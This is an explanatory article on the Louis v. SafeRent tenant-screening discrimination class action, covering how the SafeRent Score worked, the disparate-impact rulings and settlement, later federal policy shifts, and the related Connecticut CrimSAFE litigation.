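# Louis v. SafeRent: the tenant-screening score discrimination case and its settlement

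## The two applicants and how the SafeRent Score worked

*Louis v. SafeRent Solutions* was a federal class action about tenant screening, the checks that landlords and property managers ("housing providers" in the court papers) run on rental applicants. Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, two Black women in Massachusetts who paid part of their rent with housing vouchers, filed it in May 2022. They accused SafeRent Solutions, a Texas company, of selling a score that disproportionately shut out voucher holders, especially Black and Hispanic voucher holders. A judge let the discrimination claims go forward in July 2023 and approved a settlement of up to $2.275 million on 20 November 2024, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*. SafeRent denied wrongdoing. Because the case never went to trial, most of the public detail about the score comes from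 the allegations in the plaintiffs' *Amended Complaint* (2022).

### Two refusals

In the spring of 2021 Louis applied for an apartment at Granada Highlands, a complex in Malden, Massachusetts, now called Altitude Apartments. Her voucher paid about 69% of her rent. Metropolitan Management Group, which ran the complex, turned her down by email on 27 May. A staff member wrote that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy, that her SafeRent score was lower than Metropolitan's standards allowed, and that she could call the screening company if she thought its information was wrong.

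Louis wrote back on 6 July, offering references from two landlords and from employers to show that she had paid her rent on time or early for at least 16 years despite a poor credit history. Metropolitan replied four minutes later that it did not accept appeals and could not "override the outcome of the Tenant Screening", but that she was welcome to apply again when she felt the outcome would be different.

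She had already given notice at her old apartment and was looking after a granddaughter, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. Her son found her another place on Facebook Marketplace. It cost $200 a month more than the Granada Highlands apartment, had fewer amenities, and was in an area she described as less desirable, with a high crime rate.

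The plaintiffs alleged that the score was the only reason for the refusal, and that SafeRent had calculated it from debts unrelated to renting. SafeRent Solutions (2022) pointed out in its motion to dismiss (a request to end the case early) that neither woman stated her score or the minimum her housing provider had set. The complaint therefore does not show how far below the minimum Louis scored.

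Douglas had a voucher for about 57% of her rent and wanted to leave a badly maintained apartment after a shooting on the site. She applied to Millside at Heritage Park, in Canton, and Corcoran Management Company refused her in July 2021. In its letter, Corcoran attributed the refusal to a "deny comment" from the screening, which cited unsatisfactory credit and a landlord-tenant court record. Douglas appealed on her own, explaining that the eviction on her record came from a landlord who wanted the unit for a family member, and that she had more than 26 years of good history with another landlord. That appeal failed in August. She then drafted a new one with City Life/Vida Urbana, a local housing advocacy group, and Corcoran accepted her. The delay kept her in the old apartment until mid-November.

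Corcoran and Metropolitan both bought their screening from SafeRent, but only Corcoran heard appeals. Even there, reversing the result took a second attempt and an advocate's help. This difference is relevant to a dispute that continued throughout the case over whether SafeRent or its customers made these decisions.

### The parties, the vouchers and the law

SafeRent used to be CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, which is why the letters to both women named CoreLogic as the screener. Louis also sued Metropolitan, on her own behalf only, but nobody sued Corcoran.

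The third plaintiff was the Community Action Agency of Somerville, a nonprofit that helps voucher holders find apartments. Voucher holders made up about 36% of its housing caseload. Its advocates often met clients with excellent rental histories who had unrelated debts, most often store credit cards in collection. A voucher holder initially has 120 days to find a home, and loses the voucher if that time runs out and the housing authority refuses an extension. The agency argued that it could not steer people with that deadline towards buildings where they were likely to fail SafeRent's screening.

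A housing voucher is a public subsidy that a housing agency pays directly to the housing provider. With the federal voucher, known as a Section 8 or housing choice voucher, the tenant generally pays 30% of adjusted monthly income (income after deductions for things such as dependents and medical costs). The voucher covers the rest of the rent up to a local ceiling, the "payment standard". If the rent is $1,600, below the ceiling, and the tenant's adjusted income is $1,500 a month, the tenant pays $450 and the agency pays $1,150. If the tenant loses hours at work and adjusted income drops to $1,000, the tenant's share falls to $300 and the agency's rises to $1,300. According to the plaintiffs, agencies in Massachusetts in 2021 paid an average of $1,159 a month and tenants paid $423 for rent and utilities together, so at least 73% of the money came from the agency.

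The plaintiffs' complaint about the score rests mainly on the fact that most of a voucher holder's rent is paid regardless of the tenant's credit. SafeRent Solutions (2023) stressed in its reply brief that voucher tenants must still pay a portion themselves, which came to roughly 31% for Louis and 43% for Douglas. A housing provider has some reason to care whether tenants will pay that portion.

The Fair Housing Act (FHA), the US federal law against housing discrimination, covers race, national origin and other listed traits, but not voucher use. Massachusetts law also bans source-of-income discrimination, which means treating applicants worse because of how they pay, including by voucher. Louis and Douglas relied on disparate impact, the doctrine that a rule neutral on its face can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group and lacks a justification. They did not accuse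 SafeRent of intending to discriminate. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim. A class action suited this case because, as *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Their Unopposed Motion to Certify the Classes* (2024) argued, voucher holders have limited means by definition, and the cost of suing individually would very likely stop them.

### From credit file to decision

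News reports tend to call the SafeRent Score artificial intelligence. The Verge's *AI Landlord Screening Tool Will Stop Scoring Low-Income Tenants After Discrimination Suit* (2024), for example, refers to "AI-powered" scores. In court papers, the plaintiffs described a proprietary algorithm, and the Justice Department, in a filing on the government's view of the law, described an "algorithm-based" risk score. SafeRent's marketing, which the plaintiffs quoted, called it a "rules-based tenant screening tool" and said the company chose and weighted the factors by their statistical significance in predicting how a lease would turn out. These three descriptions don't mention machine learning. They fit an ordinary statistical scoring formula of the kind lenders have used for decades, although SafeRent keeps the formula secret and its exact type is unknown.

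The fullest official account of how the SafeRent Score worked is in Judge Angel Kelley's *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023). Kelley took the account from the complaint, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss must assume that the factual allegations are true, and she made no finding on whether it was accurate.

When a housing provider ordered a report on an applicant, SafeRent gathered credit-bureau data and scores, bankruptcy records, past-due accounts, payment performance and eviction history. SafeRent repeated this list in its own motion, so the inputs are among the least disputed facts in the case. The plaintiffs added that a credit history consists mainly of loan accounts, omits income and savings, and seldom includes a full record of rent paid. SafeRent claimed to use some rental payment data, but the plaintiffs alleged that this data missed most rental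 transactions.

A formula that SafeRent called Registry ScorePLUS then weighted and combined these factors. SafeRent did not disclose the weights or the specific sources of its data, and its customers could not change either. Metropolitan Management Group (2022), a paying SafeRent customer, called the method a "black box" when summarising the complaint in its motion to dismiss. The plaintiffs had not seen the weights either when they wrote the complaint, so they based their claim that credit history made up a significant part of the score on SafeRent's published description of the product.

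The SafeRent Score was a number between 200 and 800, with higher scores being better, which SafeRent sold as a measure of "lease performance risk". The company told housing providers that they could generally expect an applicant with 395 to outperform one with 385, and that high scorers pay on time, look after the property and stay longer. On this description, the score ranks applicants by risk but doesn't give the probability that any of them will miss the rent.

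Housing providers applied a cut-off to turn the score into a decision. In the complaint's example, a provider might accept everyone with 500 or more and reject everyone below. It might also add a middle band, such as 450 to 499, for applicants it would "accept with conditions", which commonly meant a larger security deposit. Some providers raised or lowered the minimum depending on how many units were empty. SafeRent wrote that each provider set its own minimum. The plaintiffs said providers chose it in consultation with SafeRent and without knowing how the score worked, and Metropolitan wrote that SafeRent offered only a limited number of options.

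SafeRent then compared the score with the cut-off and sent back "accept", "accept with conditions" or "decline". The plaintiffs alleged that the housing provider did not get the detailed credit or eviction records behind the result, and so had little to check it against. One property described its routine in a December 2021 email to Greater Boston Legal Services, which helped represent the plaintiffs: "pass the info onto CoreLogic, wait for a passing score". Between May 2020 and September 2023, more than 18,000 applications for housing in Massachusetts scored too low for an "accept".

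A hypothetical applicant shows where the scoring leaves out the voucher. She is the tenant from the earlier example, with an adjusted income of $1,500 a month and a voucher that would pay $1,150 of a $1,600 rent. She has paid her rent on time for ten years but has two store-card debts in collection. The housing provider accepts applicants who score at least 500 and accepts those who score from 450 to 499 with conditions. These cut-offs come from the complaint, and all the other figures in this example are invented.

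SafeRent pulls her records and enters the two debts into its formula. It leaves out most of her ten years of rent payments because few of them were ever reported to a credit bureau. According to the plaintiffs, the formula also has no input for her voucher or her income. If the formula returns, say, 430, the housing provider receives a "decline".

A man with the same credit file but no voucher, who would have to pay the full $1,600 a month himself, would also score 430. So would a third applicant with that file whose voucher covered the entire rent. If all three stopped paying, the housing provider would lose $450 a month on the first, $1,600 on the second and nothing on the third, yet their scores indicate equal risk.

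In a footnote to its reply brief, SafeRent denied that its algorithm failed to consider the financial benefits of vouchers, but it did not explain how the algorithm considered them. The denial is hard to reconcile with the fact, reported later in the plaintiffs' settlement memorandum, that SafeRent kept no data on which applicants held vouchers. Both could be true if the algorithm accounted for vouchers through which version of the score the housing provider chose, rather than through the applicant's file. This is a guess, but SafeRent did sell more than one version.

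### The three versions

SafeRent sold Massachusetts housing providers an Affordable Model, a Market Model and a No-Credit Model. According to the plaintiffs' memorandum, many providers used the Affordable Model to screen applicants with vouchers, so the settlement limits it more strictly than the others. The memorandum gives little beyond the names of the Market and No-Credit models. "No-Credit" could mean a formula that leaves out credit data, or one for applicants who have no credit file.

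The plaintiffs' lawyers know more because SafeRent gave them documents before a mediation session in November 2023 on what each model did and how it calculated the score, on condition that only the attorneys could see them. In their complaint, filed more than a year earlier, the plaintiffs had described the SafeRent Score as the product of a single formula, and their allegations about credit history may fit one of the three versions better than another.

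## How a neutral score can discriminate: the disparate-impact claim

The disparate-impact claim depends on a series of inferences linking what goes into the score to the kinds of applicants that housing providers refuse. The plaintiffs did not allege that SafeRent or its customers knew the race of the people they screened.

### From credit files to refusals

The chain starts with the allegation that credit history makes up a significant part of the SafeRent Score. Credit history differs by race. In the *Amended Complaint*, the plaintiffs cited Urban Institute figures for October 2021:

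| Consumers | Median credit score | Share with subprime scores |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 612 | 45.1% |
| Hispanic | 661 | 31.5% |
| White | 725 | 18.3% |

A subprime credit score is one so low that lenders offer worse terms, if they lend at all. Suppose a housing provider refused everyone with a subprime score, and its applicants had the same spread of scores as the general population. It would refuse Black applicants about 2.5 times as often as White applicants, and Hispanic applicants about 1.7 times as often, even if it never considered race. The SafeRent Score has other inputs, so the ratios for that score could be smaller or larger.

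The plaintiffs traced the gap in credit to a gap in wealth. They wrote that, as of 2017, Black families owned less than seven cents for every dollar White families owned, and Latino families less than eight. Parents with money can open a credit card in a child's name and help with the payments. Poor parents sometimes take out credit in a child's name too, leaving the child with the debt.

The argument that covers voucher holders of every race is based on income. Only low-income households qualify for a voucher, and people with low incomes tend to have lower credit scores. The plaintiffs cited a 2012 report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, which found that the median credit score was at the 34th percentile in low- and moderate-income areas and at the 52nd elsewhere.

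In the plaintiffs' account, leaving the voucher out of the formula makes matters worse because it removes the one fact that would offset a poor credit file. The Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), a trade group for credit bureaus and screening companies, quoted their brief as arguing that people need fewer resources to pay 25% of a rent than to pay all of it, "yet SafeRent is using the same yardstick for both". The plaintiffs also alleged that Black and Hispanic applicants are more likely than White applicants to use vouchers, so the omission would harm them more as a group.

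### What plaintiffs must prove and what they must plead

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a closely divided Supreme Court held that the FHA allows disparate-impact claims. It also told judges to examine these claims carefully, so that defendants would not be held liable for racial gaps they did not create or feel pressure to adopt racial quotas.

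A 2013 rule by the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the federal agency that administers the FHA, sets out the order of proof. The plaintiff must first prove that a practice "caused or predictably will cause" a discriminatory effect. The defendant must then prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. If the defendant does so, the plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same interest.

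At trial, SafeRent would presumably have cited the housing provider's interest in collecting rent. The plaintiffs had identified two alternatives. SafeRent could stop counting debts unrelated to renting, or count them only for applicants without landlord references. Louis, who had offered references from two landlords, would probably have benefited from either.

In a complaint, plaintiffs only have to allege facts that make three things plausible: a specific policy, a disparate impact, and a causal link between the two. SafeRent and Metropolitan argued in their motions to dismiss that the complaint fell short on all three.

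On 9 January, the Justice Department and HUD, which were not parties to the case, filed the *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2023) to give the court the government's view of the FHA. They rejected the defendants' reading of the law on each of the pleading disputes but took no position on how the law applied to the facts. Judge Angel Kelley ruled on 26 July 2023. She noted that Massachusetts housing law uses the same framework as the FHA, so the federal and state discrimination claims would succeed or fail together.

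### Whether a credit check can be "arbitrary"

In *Inclusive Communities* the Supreme Court wrote that private policies do not violate the disparate-impact rule unless they are "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers". The defendants took this to mean that plaintiffs must allege facts showing that a policy is all three. SafeRent Solutions argued that credit checks could not fit this description because HUD itself approves of them. A HUD handbook describes them as "one of the most common screening activities" and allows owners to reject applicants with poor credit.

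The Justice Department replied that the phrase, which comes from a 1971 employment case, only illustrates the kind of policy the doctrine targets. To allege that a policy is unnecessary, plaintiffs would have to describe a less discriminatory way of serving the defendant's interest, and at this stage the defendant has not yet had to state that interest. The department also disputed the use of the handbook, which covers subsidised apartment buildings and not vouchers. HUD's 2020 guidebook for the voucher programme lists payment of rent and utilities and care of the unit among the things owners may consider but, according to the department, omits credit scores and debts unrelated to renting.

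Kelley agreed with the government that the phrase adds nothing to what plaintiffs must plead. She found that these plaintiffs had alleged enough to meet the defendants' standard anyway, and left the meaning of HUD's guidance for later in the case. Courts elsewhere have been stricter. In *Ellis v. City of Minneapolis* (2017), which SafeRent cited, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit upheld a dismissal because the plaintiffs had no factual support for calling the policy arbitrary or unnecessary. That decision did not bind Kelley, who disagreed with its reading of *Inclusive Communities*, but it might have made a similar complaint harder to sustain in Minnesota.

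SafeRent won on one point when Kelley dismissed the plaintiffs' separate claims under the Massachusetts consumer-protection law. That law generally requires egregious conduct, and the plaintiffs had alleged none. HUD's tolerance of credit checks could have helped SafeRent against those claims, but Kelley wrote in a footnote that such permission does not affect whether a practice has a disparate impact.

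### A disparity without data on refusals

The complaint contains no figures on who got apartments and who did not. Metropolitan Management Group accepted that Black and Hispanic consumers have lower credit scores on average and that longstanding inequities have made this worse. It objected that Louis had not shown any such effect at Granada Highlands. She had not alleged what share of the tenants there were Black or Hispanic, or held vouchers.

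SafeRent had two objections to the statistics. First, it argued that plaintiffs must show that a formula as a whole has a disparate impact, since good marks on one factor may make up for bad marks on another. It relied on a 2011 appeals decision about HUD's formula for hurricane-relief grants. Second, it argued that the plaintiffs had measured the wrong people, because their race-based claim was on behalf of Black and Hispanic voucher holders but their credit figures covered everyone in the country. SafeRent added that housing authorities may turn down voucher applicants with poor credit, so those who get vouchers might have better credit than other people on low incomes.

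The objection that the credit comparison looks at the wrong people is serious. Voucher holders of all races are poor, and the racial gap in credit may be narrower among them than in the general population. If everyone in the comparison holds a voucher, leaving vouchers out of the formula does not disadvantage any racial group relative to another, so any racial gap has to come from the other inputs. The omission matters more to the source-of-income claim, which compares voucher holders with everyone else.

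The government answered that courts often do not require such precise figures even at later stages. It cited a 2019 New York case in which a judge let plaintiffs rely on national statistics to challenge a landlord's ban on tenants with criminal records. It also noted that the appeals court covering Massachusetts had accepted a challenge to a single element of a housing agency's selection process.

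Kelley found an inference sufficient at this stage. If a low credit score makes a refusal more likely, and Black and Hispanic people and voucher holders are more likely to have low scores, then a policy that relies on credit scores will disadvantage them more. She thought the risk was greater if the policy ignored the voucher. The legal test helps the plaintiffs here because it covers effects that a practice "predictably will cause" as well as those already shown in the data. She observed that bankruptcies, past-due accounts and payment performance, which are all factors in the formula, also feed into credit history. Only eviction history was somewhat separate. The court could determine later which factor caused any disparity.

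### Causation and the secret weights

*Inclusive Communities* also set a "robust causality requirement," under which a plaintiff who relies on a statistical gap must point to a policy of the defendant's that causes it. SafeRent argued that the complaint did not show whether credit history or something else caused the refusals. Douglas had an eviction on her record, which might have been enough by itself for her application to be refused. SafeRent also argued that housing providers made the decisions and that the FHA did not apply to it. Kelley rejected both of these arguments.

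In the government's view, the Supreme Court had described an existing safeguard and had not raised the standard for complaints. Kelley reasoned that the plaintiffs did not need to know how much each financial input counted, because the inputs overlap and reinforce one another and the plaintiffs had alleged racial disparities across most of them. SafeRent kept the weights secret, and she declined to penalise the plaintiffs for this "informational disadvantage". The phrase comes from *Mandala v. NTT Data* (2020), an employment case whose plaintiffs lost and which SafeRent had cited in its argument about national statistics. If Kelley had ruled otherwise, a company could have protected itself from such claims by disclosing less about its formula.

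Kelley also held that it did not matter that the defendants had not created the inequalities behind credit scores, because they "decided to rely on those inequities". This can be reconciled with the Supreme Court's concern about holding defendants liable for racial disparities they did not create, if the disparity that counts is the one in refusals. SafeRent did not cause the gap in credit scores, but the plaintiffs alleged that its product, by relying on those scores, caused a disparity in who was refused housing.

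SafeRent also objected that if companies are liable for racial disparities, they will have to collect data on race to check for them. Kelley did not resolve this objection. Courts have held that a housing provider violates the FHA by asking applicants their race, and the Supreme Court had warned against injecting race into every housing decision. The plaintiffs had indeed asked for an order that SafeRent monitor its results for discrimination against Black and Hispanic applicants.

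### What the court never tested

The ruling meant only that the allegations, if true, could support a claim, not that SafeRent Scores had a disparate impact. SafeRent recorded neither race nor voucher status, so the number of voucher holders among the 18,000 low-scoring applications and the racial breakdown of the refusals could not be determined from its own files. An expert might still have worked these out, because statisticians often estimate race from surnames and addresses, and housing agencies know who holds their vouchers.

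The parties settled before full discovery, when each side must hand over its evidence, and no court weighed an analysis of this kind. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts certified the two classes for settlement only in its *Final Approval Order* (2024). Nobody had to prove that credit history was necessary for screening voucher holders, or that one of the plaintiffs' alternatives would have worked as well.

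### Does credit history predict who pays the rent?

If the case had gone to trial, SafeRent's justification would have depended largely on whether its data predicts rent payment. Shennan Kavanagh, director of litigation at the National Consumer Law Center, which helped represent the plaintiffs, told The Verge, "There is no evidence such data is predictive of tenants paying rent" (republished in NCLC, 2024).

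This is too strong, because the industry has at least some evidence. In a brief supporting SafeRent Solutions, the CDIA cited a 2013 study by Experian, one of the large credit bureaus, that compared rental applicants by VantageScore, a common type of credit score. Applicants who scored from 501 to 699 were seven times more likely to default on their leases than those who scored at least 700.

The result is hard to use without the underlying default rates, which the CDIA's brief leaves out. If 1% of the high scorers defaulted, for example, then about 7% of the lower scorers did, and a housing provider that refused all the lower scorers would turn away 93 tenants who wouldn't have defaulted for every seven who would. Experian also has a commercial interest in the result, and it measured an ordinary credit score, not the SafeRent Score. The study may support part of the plaintiffs' case. In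 the October 2021 figures, the median scores for Black and Hispanic consumers (612 and 661) fall in Experian's riskier band, while the median for White consumers (725) falls in the safer one. If the two sets of scores are comparable, a housing provider that relied on this finding to set its minimum score at 700 would probably produce the kind of disparity the plaintiffs alleged.

The plaintiffs' own evidence is indirect. They pointed out that most credit scores estimate the chance that a borrower will fall 90 days behind on a loan in the next two years, not the chance that a tenant will miss rent. They also cited a 2019 Federal Reserve survey on which bills people would skip. Among people who expected to leave at least one bill unpaid, 45% would skip a credit card payment and 23% their rent or mortgage. Among all adults, the figures were 7% and 4%. People evidently put housing ahead of card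 debt, so a card debt in collection is weaker evidence that a tenant will miss rent than it looks. But the survey doesn't rule out that someone who skips card payments is also more likely than average to skip rent.

The CDIA also argued that scoring is fairer. Before scoring, individual reviewers judged applications by their own experience and weighed the same facts differently. A score gives identical files the same result and leaves less room for prejudice, which is a real advantage over a landlord who dislikes Black tenants. But this does not answer a disparate-impact claim, because a formula can apply the same unjustified criterion to everyone.

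None of this evidence covers voucher holders separately. SafeRent relied on a 2005 New Jersey decision, *Pasquince v. Brighton Arms Apartments*, in which the court thought it "logical and reasonable" for a landlord to worry that a voucher holder with bad credit might not pay the tenant's share. That is a judge's reasoning, not a measurement. The plaintiffs pointed out that the subsidy adjusts to income and that tenants in hardship can ask to be excused from the minimum rent some of them owe. SafeRent noted that the exemption doesn't help the landlord if the tenant asks too late or the agency refuses. A study comparing missed payments among voucher holders with good and bad credit could settle much of this, but neither the plaintiffs' complaint nor the CDIA's brief offers one.

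### Federal policy since 2025

The federal government has since moved away from the position it took in this case. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to deprioritise disparate-impact enforcement. HUD then announced that it would prioritise claims of intentional discrimination, and revoked guidance it considered inconsistent with the text of the FHA, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The revoked guidance may include the 2022 document the plaintiffs cited, which named applicant screening as a practice that could disproportionately exclude people by race.

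On 14 January 2026 HUD proposed to repeal its disparate-impact regulations, including the three-step test, and leave the standards entirely to the courts (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations*, 2026). HUD had tried to rewrite the test once before, in 2020, but a federal court in Massachusetts blocked that version before it took effect. The new proposal was not yet final on 27 April, when Lehman (2026) discussed its likely effects in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*. In mid-September the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) still described the administration as moving to eliminate the standard, which suggests that the process was not over.

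Other departments have already removed disparate impact from their rules under other laws. The Justice Department did so in December 2025 for its rules under Title VI, which bans discrimination in federally funded programmes. The Transportation Department announced a similar step in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

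Private plaintiffs can still bring the claims that Louis and Douglas brought. HUD cannot overturn the Supreme Court's reading of the FHA by repealing its own rule, and the Act lets individuals sue without the government. The appeals court covering Massachusetts recognised disparate-impact claims in 2000, 13 years before HUD had a rule on them. In *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, the lawyer Harry Kelly (2026) therefore advised housing providers to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects even if HUD withdraws its regulations.

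Plaintiffs would lose a uniform test, although many courts have adopted the three steps as their own and could keep using them. They would probably not get a supportive brief from the Justice Department either. A larger risk is that the Supreme Court changes its position on disparate impact. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) reports signs in the Court's recent decisions that it was reassessing the doctrine's role.

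State law is less exposed to all this. Massachusetts recognises disparate impact under its own housing statute, and its ban on source-of-income discrimination never depended on the FHA. In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states issued guidance saying that federal and state civil rights protections, including those in housing, remain enforceable and that they will keep enforcing them.

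## Whether a company that only scores applicants can be liable

SafeRent's main defence was that the FHA did not apply to it. SafeRent was not a landlord, and housing providers set the minimum score and decided whom to accept. The Justice Department quoted SafeRent's brief as arguing that the Act does not cover companies that "only offer services to assist those that do make housing decisions". The company had already used this defence in a Connecticut court under its earlier name. CoreLogic's *Memorandum in Support of Its Motion to Dismiss* (2018) said that the company "is not a landlord", and CoreLogic's *Reply Memorandum in Support of Its Motion to Dismiss* added that it did not set the criteria for judging tenants.

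If this defence succeeds, rejected applicants can sue only the housing providers, one at a time. Metropolitan could then have blamed the score for Louis's rejection, while SafeRent held Metropolitan responsible.

### Whom the Act covers

The FHA makes it unlawful to refuse to rent a home because of race or national origin, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one. A second provision bans discrimination in the terms of a rental and in services connected with it. Neither provision specifies who it applies to. In its January 2023 filing, the Justice Department argued that the Act therefore applies to anyone who engages in the banned conduct. It cited a HUD regulation that makes people liable for their own conduct if a discriminatory housing practice results. It also listed decisions applying the Act to lenders, insurers, appraisers, developers and local governments, most of which never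 choose a tenant.

That November, the U.S. Department of Justice developed the argument in the Connecticut appeal, where it filed the *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* as a non-party. It argued that the Act already forbids refusing to rent and refusing to negotiate, which covers most of what a landlord might do, so "otherwise make unavailable" must refer mainly to other conduct, including conduct by other companies.

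The closest comparison in the government's brief is to home insurance. In a 1992 case against an insurer, the federal appeals court in Chicago reasoned, "No insurance, no loan; no loan, no house." The insurer could be liable even though the lender could have waived its insurance requirement. The government argued that a good screening report has become a similar prerequisite for renting.

The comparison is imperfect because an insurer that turns a buyer down withholds something the buyer needs, while a screening company supplies a report that the housing provider can in principle ignore. Whether providers do ignore such reports is a factual question that may have different answers for different products.

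### Why Kelley let the claims proceed

Kelley agreed with the government that the Act can apply to a screening company. She then found that the complaint plausibly alleged that SafeRent had real control over who got an apartment. SafeRent marketed its score as a way to "automate human judgment", and it alone controlled the formula, which housing providers could not see or change. Metropolitan had said it could not override the result. If all this was true, then in the complaint's words, SafeRent "effectively controls the decision to approve or reject a rental application".

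She rejected SafeRent's argument about causation for the same reasons. She wrote that, at this stage, the policy and its effect could be traced to SafeRent "even if housing providers also play a role". She also quoted an earlier ruling's warning that a housing provider could otherwise use an intermediary to discriminate on its behalf.

Metropolitan's email is weaker evidence than it looks, because Metropolitan's refusal to override the score may have been its own rule and not a limit of the product. At trial, SafeRent could have pointed to Corcoran, which accepted Douglas on appeal, to show that housing providers made the final decisions. The plaintiffs could have answered that the score determined the outcome whenever nobody appealed.

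### The route through Massachusetts law

SafeRent argued that Massachusetts housing law was even narrower than the FHA. Its textual argument was stronger here, because the relevant sections list the kinds of people and businesses they cover. But another section makes it unlawful "to aid, abet, incite, compel or coerce" a violation by someone else. The state's highest court had held in *DiLiddo v. Oxford Street Realty* (2007) that this provision can cover defendants who play a role in selecting tenants. Kelley relied on that decision, so she did not need to decide the plaintiffs' alternative argument that SafeRent counted as a provider of credit services.

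This ruling mattered most for the source-of-income claim, since White voucher holders had no claim against SafeRent under the FHA.

The defendants also disputed standing, the requirement that a plaintiff have a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Kelley found that Louis had standing against Metropolitan because her replacement apartment cost more. SafeRent argued that Louis could not challenge the terms of a rental she was never offered. Kelley answered that the law also covers the privilege of renting itself. The Community Action Agency of Somerville had standing because its staff had to spend extra time finding apartments for clients whom the screening had excluded.

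After the ruling, the claims stood as follows:

| Claim | Against SafeRent | Against Metropolitan (by Louis only) |
|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin, FHA | Survived | Survived |
| Race, Massachusetts housing law | Survived | Survived |
| Source of income, Massachusetts housing law | Survived | Survived |
| Unfair practices, Massachusetts consumer-protection law (chapter 93A) | Dismissed | Not brought |

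### The same company in Connecticut

The earlier ruling that Kelley quoted came from *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions*. The defendant was SafeRent under its former name, and the case concerned CrimSAFE, its product for checking criminal records.

In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked if her son Mikhail could move in with her in Windham, Connecticut. An accident the year before had left him unable to walk or talk, and he was ready to leave his nursing home. WinnResidential, which managed the building, ran his name through CrimSAFE. The report read "Record(s) Found", and the on-site manager refused him. The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which was withdrawn in April 2017. WinnResidential accepted him that June, after his mother complained to a state agency, and later agreed to pay $50,000 to settle her complaint.

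Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, an advocacy group, sued CoreLogic in 2018. They argued that screening by criminal record disproportionately excluded Black and Latino applicants.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Memorandum of Decision on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2019), Judge Vanessa Bryant refused to dismiss the case against CoreLogic. CoreLogic argued that WinnResidential had picked the screening criteria. Bryant replied that CoreLogic had written the form that listed all the choices. According to the complaint, CoreLogic also gave WinnResidential no details of the record, so its screening decision was effectively final. Bryant wrote that CoreLogic had a duty not to sell a product that would cause customers to unwittingly break housing law. She also accepted a second basis for liability, that CoreLogic might have acted as WinnResidential's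 agent.

SafeRent told Kelley that the 2019 ruling depended on this agency theory and on CoreLogic's power to stop the discrimination, neither of which Louis and Douglas had alleged. Kelley thought this misread the decision, whose central holding was that a screening company can be liable for its own conduct.

The disparate-impact claim in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* went to trial after a further ruling, Bryant (2020). According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the judge pointed out that CrimSAFE grouped some traffic accidents with vandalism, so a housing provider could not screen out vandals without also screening out people who had been in those accidents. This is the part of the Connecticut case closest to the complaint in *Louis* about a formula that customers cannot change.

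### What the trial showed

Bryant heard ten days of evidence without a jury and ruled for CoreLogic. Much of the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Memorandum of Decision and Order* (2023) rests on how housing providers set up CrimSAFE. They filled in a grid with a row for each of 36 kinds of offence and four columns that separated felonies from lesser offences and convictions from charges. In each cell they entered how many years to look back, up to 99 for convictions and seven for charges. CrimSAFE then reported only the records that met these settings. In one pool of applicants, CoreLogic's unfiltered product reported a criminal record for 14%, and CrimSAFE reported one for 6%.

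The allegation that providers could not see the records was wrong. CrimSAFE gave every new user full access by default. WinnResidential had turned off that access for on-site staff because it feared that leasing commissions would influence them, but its executives could still open the records. CoreLogic also trained customers to check each record against their own policies, and its standard report included the same instruction.

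Some evidence suggested that CrimSAFE made the leasing decisions. CoreLogic had advertised it as delivering an "accept/decline leasing decision" and sparing staff from interpreting records. WinnResidential had told the state agency that it did not know the facts behind the findings and trusted the results. One of its regional managers testified that he believed CrimSAFE decided who qualified. Bryant gave more weight to newer marketing material and a senior executive's testimony, and she did not find the manager credible. She concluded that CoreLogic's connection to the refusal was too "tenuous" for the company to have made housing unavailable.

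Her judgment came out six days before Kelley's ruling. Kelley distinguished it in a footnote because it followed a full trial and involved a different product and different facts.

### What the appeals court decided

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers Connecticut, New York and Vermont, heard *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* on 20 November 2024, the day the *Louis* settlement won final approval. Judge Menashi wrote the precedential opinion, which the court issued on 20 February 2026. Neither of the other two judges wrote separately.

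The court rejected the defence that SafeRent had raised in both cases, holding that the FHA "does not exclude any class of defendants" and that a company can be liable without being the housing provider. Bryant had therefore been wrong to treat coverage as a separate question to settle first. She should have asked whether CoreLogic caused the refusal as part of the first step of the disparate-impact test.

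CoreLogic still won, because the court agreed with Bryant that the company had not caused the refusal in the legal sense. In *Bank of America v. Miami* (2017), the Supreme Court had required a "direct relation" between the defendant's conduct and the injury. A foreseeable injury is not enough, and liability generally stops at the first step in the causal chain. After CoreLogic supplied CrimSAFE, WinnResidential chose the settings, decided which staff could see the records, and ruled on the application.

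Arroyo argued that CoreLogic could have prevented the harm by leaving out old records and charges that never led to a conviction. The court replied that federal law lets screening companies report charges less than seven years old. Supplying lawful information does not violate the FHA merely because a customer might misuse it.

She also relied on the "cat's paw" theory from employment law, under which a company can be liable if an unbiased manager fires a worker because of a biased supervisor's false complaints. The theory applies when the decision-maker is a "mere conduit" for someone else. The court found that WinnResidential was not a mere conduit because it had applied its own screening policies, which "did not originate with CoreLogic".

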